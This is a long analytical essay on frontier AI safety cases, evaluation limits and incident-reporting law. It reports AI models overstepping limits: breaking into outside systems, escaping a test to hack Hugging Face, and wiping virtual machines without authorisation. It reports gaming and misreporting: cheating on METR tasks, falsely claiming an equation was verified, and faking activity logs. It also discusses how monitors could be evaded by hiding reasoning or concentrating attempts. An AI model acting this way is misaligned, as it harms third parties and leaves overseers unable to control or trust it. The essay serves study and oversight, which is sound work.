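A monitor that catches only a tenth of attempts would have a 96% chance of catching at least one of thirty if the attempts were independent. But they may not be, because a model that has learned which actions the monitor doesn't cover could use only those in all thirty attempts. The chance of catching any would then be close to zero.

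METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent weeks at Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to beat. This conclusion depends on models planning in writing, so evidence that models can conceal their reasoning would also weaken the control argument.

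Anthropic's record with its own tests is less encouraging. It did not find three cases of Claude models breaking into outside systems until it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests after the events at OpenAI. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The search missed a fourth case, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

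These cases do not show that a scheming model would escape notice. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic found no evidence that the models had tried to evade oversight. But models that were making no effort to hide still went unnoticed for months. The same article reports that Anthropic told investors in its October stock market flotation filing that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle or diffuse misbehaviour. These limits bear directly on the second and third steps of the argument.

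Anthropic claims only that its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to limit the harm if severe misalignment were pervasive and unknown. thezvi considers even this too optimistic, because misalignment that had escaped every check so far would probably escape the next one too.

The last two claims address risks that the rest of the argument leaves out. Anthropic considers its eight pathways sufficient because they are the plausible ones it could think of after careful work. thezvi replies that a company tends to prepare for the dangers on its list, so handling those well is little evidence that it would handle a danger nobody listed. Anthropic also rates the risk of deliberately engineered misalignment as low, because an insider or an AI system would struggle to plant it undetected and few people would have a motive.

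### Why the total came out higher than its parts

Anthropic names four ways it might be wrong. Its models may be better at concealment than it believes. Abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow. Models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. Context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. According to thezvi's summary, the claims together would support a rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because of increased uncertainty. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

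Invented numbers show how uncertainty alone can raise a total. Suppose that, if Anthropic is right about concealment, there is a 1% chance of severe hidden misalignment and safeguards would fail to prevent 20% of the harm. The expected loss is 0.2% of the full harm. Now allow a one-in-ten chance that the models can hide far better than the tests suggest. In that case, suppose that the chance of hidden misalignment is 10% and safeguards would fail to prevent 90% of the harm, for a loss of 9%. Altogether,

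0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 9% = 1.08%

That is more than five times the original estimate, and over four-fifths of it comes from the possibility that one claim is wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities.

A simpler objection to "very low", raised by thezvi, is that Anthropic rated engineered misalignment alone as low, and the total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts. He thinks "low" would be right even for a reader who accepted every claim.

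Anthropic also asked Claude to review the assessment and published the review. This resembles Clymer's deference argument, although the reviewer belongs to the family of models under assessment. Claude raised a concern, which thezvi shares, that models may have learned to do well on the alignment assessment without being as aligned as their results suggest.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has described the risk in nearly the same words since its first report. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from models deployed in summer 2025 at "very low, but not fully negligible". NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* gave the February rating for Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low",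 but higher than for previous models.

| Date | Document | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report on deployed models | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Update on Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| July 2026 | System card for Claude Opus 5 | Very low |
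| August 2026 | Company-wide risk report | Low |
| September 2026 | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |

The table mixes ratings of single models with ratings of everything the company runs, so the steps are not strictly comparable. A rating can also change because Anthropic has learned more about its models, even if the models themselves have not changed. The fourth break-in happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 4.6 "very low" in February but did not find the incident until August. Since it later raised its rating because of similar incidents, it might well have chosen different words in February had it known.

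The order of the argument also changed. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 first gave reasons for expecting the model to be benign, then the results of the alignment assessment, and then reasons for thinking that the model could not undermine that assessment. By August, Anthropic had moved that last claim, about concealment, to the front. This order is better because good assessment results mean little until the developer has shown that the model could not have faked them.

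Anthropic has corrected earlier documents too. Three days after publishing the April update, it narrowed a passage about future risks to cover only alignment failures similar to those it had found in Mythos Preview. It also clarified that testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. In August it corrected the February risk report after discovering that its filters for biological weapons had been off for a large number of contractors' conversations. This matters because every control argument assumes that the safeguards are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company's inference that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

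### What a word without a number commits the company to

A "low" risk rating commits Anthropic to very little by itself. Its policy's plan for sabotage risk consists of reporting, so the move from "very low" to "low" did not oblige the company to stop or restrict anything. Axios reports that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 but was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, but GovAI notes that the company describes them as ambitious, not as hard commitments.

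A rating of "very low" is also hard to prove wrong. One member of a review board might take it to mean one chance in a hundred and another one in ten thousand, and both could approve the same report. If a catastrophe followed, Anthropic could truthfully reply that unlikely events sometimes happen. SB 53 bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a prosecutor would find it easier to challenge the factual claims supporting the rating, such as a false claim that monitors covered a particular system, than the rating itself.

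Numerical estimates would be easier to compare than words such as "low". A board could compare the estimate with the most risk it would accept, and a reader could see whether the August increase was twofold or fiftyfold. But nobody has the data for a reliable estimate, because no AI system has caused a catastrophe of this kind. A figure such as 0.3% would rest on the same judgments as the word and might look more scientific than it is. Giving a wide range would be more honest, and would at least show whether "very low" and "low" overlap.

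The ratings are ordered, so Anthropic has told readers that it considers the risk higher than it did in spring, and it will have to explain itself if it lowers the rating again. For now, readers can learn more from the reasons for the rating than from the rating itself.

### What METR saw, and where it disagreed

Outside readers can test those reasons only as far as the company lets them. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts and other material. Anthropic (2025) says it also asked METR to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. METR agreed with the company's assessment of the risk.

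It had similar access for Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of that report. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

METR was harsher about a different section of the February risk report, where Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research and development, in any field, was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. Its reviewers had seen non-public material as well as the report. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version and issued an updated review to cover the changes, but did not change its verdict on the argument.

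A reviewer can reject a safety case's argument and still believe its conclusion. But a rating that happens to be right for one model doesn't help assess the next, whereas a sound argument would show which facts need checking again.

The review of the August misalignment section had a narrower basis. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers say its comments changed none of their conclusions. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. Reviewers who see only the finished report can find a gap in the reasoning, but they would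 have trouble discovering a log the company never searched. The fourth break-in came to light through preparations for a different piece of METR's work, which required Anthropic to assemble the actual transcripts.

Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has had the power to request an outside review of a risk report. It had not used that power for the August report, and thezvi urged it to do so next time.

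### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, would require staff to argue that a model is safe while it is still being trained. Anthropic's August report, by contrast, covered models that had existed for at least a month. In the invented case, a document due during training would have given the company a reason to look for the fault before handing over its computers.

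A report on a model still in development is harder to write than one on a finished model. An inability argument based on one week's version may be out of date by the next, and a monitor that catches misbehavior in an early version may miss it in a later one. OpenAI would have to decide how often to repeat its tests and how much the model can improve before the old results no longer apply.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already contained the basis for these arguments in the five claims it accepts, which cover inability, trust and control. For each route to severe harm, one well-supported claim can be enough. Anthropic instead adds up its estimates across several kinds of misalignment to assess the remaining risk. OpenAI's method makes it clearer which claim the argument relies on, while Anthropic's makes it easier to see that several claims depend on the same assumption.

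The two companies also differ in what outsiders can read. Anthropic published its argument, including an account of an unreleased model. SB 53 requires no public document about a model still in training, and OpenAI (2026) says some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements. OpenAI would therefore largely decide whether anyone outside the company saw a safety case for a training run.

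Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent is its safety case review for models that could greatly accelerate AI research. The company's two levels for instrumental reasoning match the order in which Clymer's arguments would fail. At level 1, the inability argument fails. At level 2, the control argument, which relies on monitoring the model's reasoning, may fail too.

Meta's 2025 "uniquely enable" test is a relative kind of inability argument, since a dangerous model could still pass if other tools offered the same help. Anthropic separately estimates the absolute risk from its models and the risk they add to a world in which other developers have similar ones. A relative test is of little use for a rogue model inside Meta, because a similar model at another company would not make Meta's own model any safer.

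METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the closest thing to a common argument across these companies, though it came from outside them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside their own organisations. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The assessment covered the four weeks to 16 March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

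## Can the tests support what the reports claim?

If a developer claims that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, testers can check by giving the model hard tasks and seeing whether it fails. A claim that the model would not cause a catastrophe is harder to check, because it depends on how the model behaves when nobody is testing it, and testers can only observe its behavior during tests.

Even a test of ability is an imperfect guide to what a model cannot do, because a model that fails a task might have succeeded with a better prompt or more time. OpenAI accepts in the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of summer 2026, that its capability tests give only a lower bound on what the model can do. A safety case needs an upper bound, so the argument that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe works best when its test results fall far short of what that would take.

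### How long a task can the model finish?

METR measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR estimates this by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. Task length is measured in human working time, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) cautions that the time horizon does not measure how long a model can keep running.

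A short horizon supports an inability argument well. METR put the horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Partly on that basis, it judged that the model was an improvement on its predecessors that added little risk from automated AI research or rogue replication. Corrupting a research programme would probably take much longer than even the top of that range.

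The same method gave no usable answer for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR scores such attempts:

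| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks and does not treat any of the three as a robust measurement. The middle range extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

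Long tasks are scarce, so a few attempts can change the estimate a lot. Suppose a model handles nearly everything shorter than 16 hours, and METR gives it eight tasks of exactly that length. It solves two legitimately, cheats on four and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 25% and the model's horizon is below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 75% and the horizon is above 16 hours. If METR discards the cheating attempts, the rate is 50%, but it rests on only four tasks.

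Neither the lowest score nor the highest is right for a safety case. METR's standard method leaves out rule-breaking, a skill that a misaligned model would use. But finding the answer key does not show that a model could do 270 hours of real research, which has no answer key.

METR instead relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. This is a reasonable judgement, but a trend cannot rule out a sudden jump in capabilities, and Anthropic said such a jump could make its own risk assessment wrong. The conclusion also does not establish that the model could not cause a catastrophe, because a model could skew its successor's training without being able to replace a whole research staff.

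Longer tasks would make measurement possible again, but they are expensive, because confirming that a task takes an expert a month means paying an expert for a month. Until longer tasks are available, developers have to use substitutes, such as OpenAI's proxy tests for long-range autonomy.

### When the model knows about the test

METR focused on ability because it thinks that, for current models, ability limits catastrophic loss of control more than tendency does. It expects tendency to matter more as models improve, but tendency is harder to test because a model may recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

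Awareness can make a model look safer without changing how it behaves in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks when it suspects nothing, and never when it suspects a test. Then

misbehaviour in tests = 10% × share of tests in which it suspects nothing

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks and 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise, but never in tests it recognises. If it recognises half its tests, testers see misbehaviour in 5% of them. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 90% of its tests, testers see misbehaviour in 1% and may conclude that training has worked, even though the rate in real tasks is still 10%.

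OpenAI's 2026 system cards report how often models mention in their written reasoning that they may be in a test. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the figures for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

| Model | Tester and type of test | Cases with stated awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AI Security Institute, safety research tasks | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AI Security Institute, sabotage already under way | 9% |
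| GPT-5.6 Sol | Apollo Research, deception and sabotage | 16% (an early GPT-5.5: 43%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, simulated internal coding | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, simulated internal coding | 9.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% (GPT-5.5: 27.7%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |

These rates depend heavily on the test. GPT-5.5 scored 43% in one Apollo comparison and 27.7% in another, so readers cannot infer a trend by comparing one card with the next. The rates also count only awareness that the model writes down. Apollo cautioned that Sol's low figure could mean that the model detected fewer tests or that its awareness had become less visible. In one of Apollo's tests for deliberate underperformance, Sol was entirely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples, so suspecting a test does not necessarily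 enable a model to pass it.

Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw in Astra were not substantial evidence either way. It cited Astra's high awareness of being tested and the fact that it had only three days for testing.

OpenAI mainly addresses this problem by making the test look like ordinary work. In a method it calls deployment simulation, it takes real tasks from its staff's past use, keeps each conversation up to a certain point, and has the new model continue from there while another model imitates the computer system's responses. When a judge model was asked to pick the real continuation from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time for Astra, whereas a perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time.

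In this simulation, Astra drew 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra drew about 57% fewer. Awareness that the models mentioned therefore does not explain the improvement, but they could still have recognised tests without saying so, and that could explain it.

A model can also behave worse because it suspects it is being tested. The UK institute put Astra into simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated outsiders in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacked only because it had correctly recognised a simulation, the result is weak evidence of how it would act on real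 systems. But the institute noted that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models had acted outside their authority after wrongly stating that parts of their environment were simulated.

Even without evaluation awareness, a test can only put a limit on how common a behaviour is. In one Apollo task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained the harm that false labels would do, it falsified none in 20,000. If a behaviour has probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, and this falls to 5% when

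p ≈ 3 / n

After 20,000 clean runs, testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 6,700, which could still mean up to about 150 cases in a million tasks. The calculation also assumes that the real tasks resemble the tests, but here a few sentences of explanation changed the result.

### What OpenAI reported about GPT-5.6 Sol before July's events

The opening summary of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) disclosed that the model had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended, "though absolute rates remain low". OpenAI released the final card on 9 July, and the June preview contained the same warning.

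The evidence came from a deployment simulation of coding work inside OpenAI. A monitor graded each action from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI found more level 3 actions from the model than from GPT-5.5, and none at level 4. In one case, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. It could not find them, so it wiped three others without asking. In another, it wrote in a research draft that it had verified an equation when it knew it had not. OpenAI suspected that the model's greater persistence was part of the cause, and advised users to supervise it on long coding tasks.

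Later that month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The incident centred on difficult problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, so OpenAI built a new test from the hardest of them. It also planted an easier target, which the model was not authorised to attack, in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, running at maximum reasoning effort with its production safeguards off, mounted a substantial attack on the planted target 55.4% of the time. In a separate test of mostly low-stakes office tasks, it tried to get round a warning or access restriction in 64% of runs.

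These figures do not contradict the card. OpenAI chose the hacking problems because they were the likeliest to tempt a model into cheating, whereas "low" described routine coding. OpenAI later reported figures from a similar simulation for Astra's card, in which Sol drew 73 flags at level 3 or above in 54,218 tasks:

73 / 54,218 ≈ 0.13%, or about one task in 740

The card correctly described the kind of misbehaviour to expect, but its headline rate was a poor guide to what the model would do on a nearly impossible hacking problem.

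A better clue appeared much further into the card. The UK institute found that Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples in its cybersecurity tests, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. On one impossible task, Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute. OpenAI reported this among the results from external testers but left it out of the opening summary. Someone who read only the summary would have learned that the rates were low, but not that they were higher in the institute's cybersecurity tests.

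### If the model's reasoning says less

Much of the evidence about a model's tendencies comes from reading its chain of thought, so the reliability of that evidence depends on the model's monitorability. OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol about as monitorable as GPT-5.5 on average. The UK institute found that monitors that read Sol's reasoning remained effective, while monitors that saw only its actions were much less reliable. When the institute placed Sol partway through an act of sabotage, the model actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of cases. In 76% of those cases, it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning without disclosing it to the user.

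According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Besides live monitoring, OpenAI uses the chain of thought to identify misbehaviour in its deployment simulation and to measure evaluation awareness. Astra's lower count of serious flags could therefore mean better behaviour, less revealing reasoning, or both. Tests that score the model's actions are more convincing. Astra never attacked the planted target, and it tried to get round restrictions in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. These results are good evidence of improvement, at least in the situations OpenAI tested.

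METR anticipated this difficulty in June. It was somewhat reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour, because a company that catches and reports cheating would probably catch something worse. METR wrote that it might become more worried if later models showed much less of this misbehaviour, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. It added that a traditional evaluation before release cannot settle the question, because outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

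By this reasoning, frequent misbehaviour is reassuring and rare misbehaviour is suspicious, so a developer cannot make its case by counting incidents. It has to measure separately how much its monitors catch, for example by having people or models misbehave on purpose, as METR's researcher did at Anthropic.

### Predicting loss of control from a score

Nobody can safely wait for a real loss of control to find out which tests would have predicted it. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead checks whether short, cheap tests predict how models behave in longer simulations.

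They scored 13 models on three factors, using 29 tests of 13 characteristics. Misaligned motive covers characteristics such as self-preservation and power-seeking. Harm-enabling capability covers autonomy, hacking and knowledge relevant to weapons. Monitoring evasion includes deception, sabotage and awareness of the situation. They then multiplied the three:

loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

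The three factors are multiplied, so a model that scores 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 gets 0.12 overall. A model with no misaligned motive scores zero, however capable it is.

The researchers wrote 20 scenarios for the simulations and made 20 versions of each, giving 400 cases. In one scenario, an agent short of memory could free some up by shutting down another agent's program. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved the harmful objective and a separate monitor missed it when reviewing the completed record.

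Across the 13 models, the correlation between score and average failure rate was 0.84. For individual models in individual scenarios, it was 0.57. Squaring these figures shows that the score accounts for about 71% of the variation in average failure rates between models, but about 32% of the variation when each model is considered in each scenario. A company could therefore use the score to decide which models need closer study, but it would help much less in predicting where a particular model will fail.

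Huang and colleagues also found that capability alone did not explain the differences between models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini failed more often, which the researchers attribute to the difference in monitoring evasion. This supports not using capability as the only trigger for misalignment safeguards. The models were generally good at recognising their situation, averaging 0.71, but much less inclined to act on it, averaging 0.21 for sabotage and 0.18 for deliberate underperformance.

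The main limit, which the researchers acknowledge, is that they validated the score only in contained simulations. With 13 models, a standard 95% interval around the 0.84 correlation runs from roughly 0.54 to 0.95, and five of the models belong to one family, Alibaba's Qwen. The researchers also built each scenario around characteristics that the score measures, so some correlation was likely from the start. In one published example, the instructions told the agent to keep a hidden copy of material it was supposed to destroy. A model that complies is obeying a bad instruction, which may not predict what it would do unprompted.

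The score also leaves out the access a company gives its model. The hypothetical research model would score the same in a sealed test environment as with permission to edit training code.

### Does combining the evidence solve the problem?

Developers reply that they do not rely on any single test. OpenAI treats the model's alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. In Astra's card, it interprets its alignment results alongside the remaining failures, the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. Anthropic also combines several partial arguments. This is sensible because one test can cover what another misses. METR could still reach a view of GPT-5.6 Sol after its time horizon measurement failed because it had other benchmark scores and OpenAI's incident reports.

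How much the combination adds depends on whether the checks fail for different reasons. Suppose three checks each miss a fifth of hidden faults. If their misses are independent, the share of faults that gets past all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

If all three miss the same faults, it is still 20%. OpenAI's simulation results, its awareness figures and much of its monitoring rely on the model's written reasoning, so all of them could weaken at once if that reasoning became less revealing. Adding another test based on the same text would help little.

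Evidence from a model's actions is more independent. OpenAI reports that many highly destructive acts would be incriminating enough for a monitor to catch from the model's actions alone. It concedes that such a monitor struggles with subtler misbehaviour, because a model that deliberately does poor safety research looks much like one that is simply bad at it. The combined evidence is therefore strongest against sudden, visible damage and weakest against subtle corruption of research, which is Anthropic's main concern in its sabotage threshold.

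GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful test of the developers' reply because so many people examined it before release. The model broke rules to finish its work in OpenAI's simulation, METR's coding tasks and the UK institute's cybersecurity tests. Apollo found no evidence of substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in earlier models, which is compatible with the other results because a model can break rules without a hidden plan. The combined evidence identified the danger, but OpenAI summarised the evidence with the rate from routine coding. No rule required OpenAI to put the least reassuring result first.

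## When must a company report that a model has escaped its control?

System cards and risk reports describe what a developer expects of its models. An incident report covers something a model has already done, so it can show that those expectations were wrong. In California, frontier developers must report every "critical safety incident" to Cal OES, the state's emergency office. Under the definition that the California Legislature wrote into SB 53, an event counts if it fits any of these descriptions:

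- Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised changing or copying of them, results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens within an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

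Only the deception clause can apply before an injury or a catastrophe. Most people would call a model rogue if it copied its own weights to an outside computer and kept running there, but its developer would not have to report this unless someone was harmed. The deception clause might apply if the model had deceived its developer to get out. SB 53 does not define loss of control, but the injury requirement excludes many cases. For example, an escaped model that closed a port for a week would not count as a reportable incident unless it injured someone or did more than $1 billion in damage.

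The deception clause best fits the invented research model, which hid its extra computing power from its log. The company would have to decide whether the false log showed "materially increased" risk, but the act sets no baseline for the increase. The company's latest risk assessment would be a natural one. If the company had rated the risk low because it trusted the logs, a false log would be a reason to raise the rating.

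The report need only give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use. It does not have to explain the cause or what the developer has changed, and the developer can amend it later. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty, but the act sets no penalty for them.

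### Who knew about the Hugging Face intrusion, and when

OpenAI detected irregular activity by its agents in May 2026, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. In July, its agents escaped their test environment during a test of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* dates the start of the attack to 9 July, while OpenAI's technical report puts it between 11 and 13 July.

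Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without help from OpenAI. On 16 July it announced that it had been hit by an automated attack of more than 17,000 actions. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had not yet connected the attack with its own test. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and told the public the next day.

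European officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told California legislators at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

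The public learned much more on 26 August, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the results of an inquiry that OpenAI had allowed. About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Mission Local reports that agents had also faked parts of their activity logs. The inquiry covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the activity in May. The investigators had also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded.

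If California had required a report, the 15-day period would probably have started on 20 July, when OpenAI discovered its part in the attack, and ended on 4 August. By then Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack, and OpenAI had admitted responsibility.

### Did the intrusion really fall outside California's law?

Nobody has reported a death or injury from the intrusion, so neither the weights clause nor the loss-of-control clause applies. Nobody has reported damage near $1 billion either, which rules out the clause on catastrophic risks that materialise and leaves only the deception clause.

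The law's exclusion is narrower than KQED suggested when it wrote that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". It applies to deception only within an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deceptive techniques that subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It would cover a test in which staff invite a model to disable its monitor to see whether it will. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had told them to hack, but had not told them to mislead OpenAI.

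OpenAI could reply that it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, so an attack on its security controls was within the test. This explains the escape better than it explains the false logs. The exclusion also appears only in the deception clause, so if the escaped agents had injured someone, OpenAI would have had to report it even though they were in a test.

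Faked logs look like a deceptive technique against a developer's monitoring, so the remaining question is whether they demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents had together carried out an unsupervised cyberattack, which SB 53 lists in its definition of catastrophic risk. Their willingness to do this for the answers to a test makes a far more damaging attack seem more likely. But Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, and Hardwareluxx reports that Hugging Face's other customer-facing models and datasets were unaffected. A break-in of that size causes far less than a billion dollars in damage.

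The state's conclusion is defensible, but on the published facts, OpenAI at least arguably had a duty to report. Mission Local does not report which condition Snow thought was missing. He also spoke 16 days before the inquiry's findings came out, and the falsified logs are the strongest reason to apply the deception clause. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) makes the careful general claim that no breakout so far has "clearly" met the bar.

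### Fifteen days, 72 hours and "undue delay"

California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule covers an event only if it is already a critical safety incident under the statute, although Fischer and Presta describe the rule as covering "any accident" that poses such a risk. Suppose an escaped agent is inside a hospital's network and could switch off equipment at any moment. If it has hurt nobody and has not deceived its developer, the event fits none of the four descriptions of a critical safety incident, so the rule does not apply.

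From the start of 2027, New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 shorten the reporting period to 72 hours, according to Fischer and Presta, but they use essentially the same definition. A company that doesn't have to report an escape to California therefore usually wouldn't have to report it to New York or Illinois either.

In the European Union, providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The deadlines depend on how severe the incident is (Christoph 2026, *The EU's Real AI Leverage*).

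| Jurisdiction | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Injury, catastrophic harm, or deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent threat to life or of serious injury | Cal OES; for the 24-hour rule, an appropriate authority |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | State authorities |
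| European Union | A "serious incident" | Without undue delay, with deadlines that vary by severity | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |

Lawyers disagree about whether the European definition covers a break-in that injures nobody. Fischer and Presta summarise the definition as death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property, and think it arguably leaves out the Hugging Face attack. The Commission's guidelines add cybersecurity breaches but are not binding. Fischer and Presta link to Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), but he argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable and that future ones may not be.

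The Commission also has to show that the AI Act applied during a test. According to a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Commission will not apply the rules while a model is in testing, but it will if the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the Commission says happened with Hugging Face. On this reading, a developer would have nothing to report if its model tried to escape and failed. Knowing about the attempt would still be useful to a regulator, since the next model might succeed.

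No federal law in the United States clearly requires companies to report that a model has escaped their control. In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the reporting process. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says that federal agencies published incident-response practices the next day, but that these are voluntary.

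Outsiders who discover an escape have a clearer way to report it in California than in the EU. Anyone can report a critical safety incident to Cal OES, which must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the EU's general complaints tool does not accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers. Those providers' staff can use an anonymous whistleblower channel, and companies that build on a provider's model can complain to the Commission, but the operator of a website that an agent has broken into might not belong to either group.

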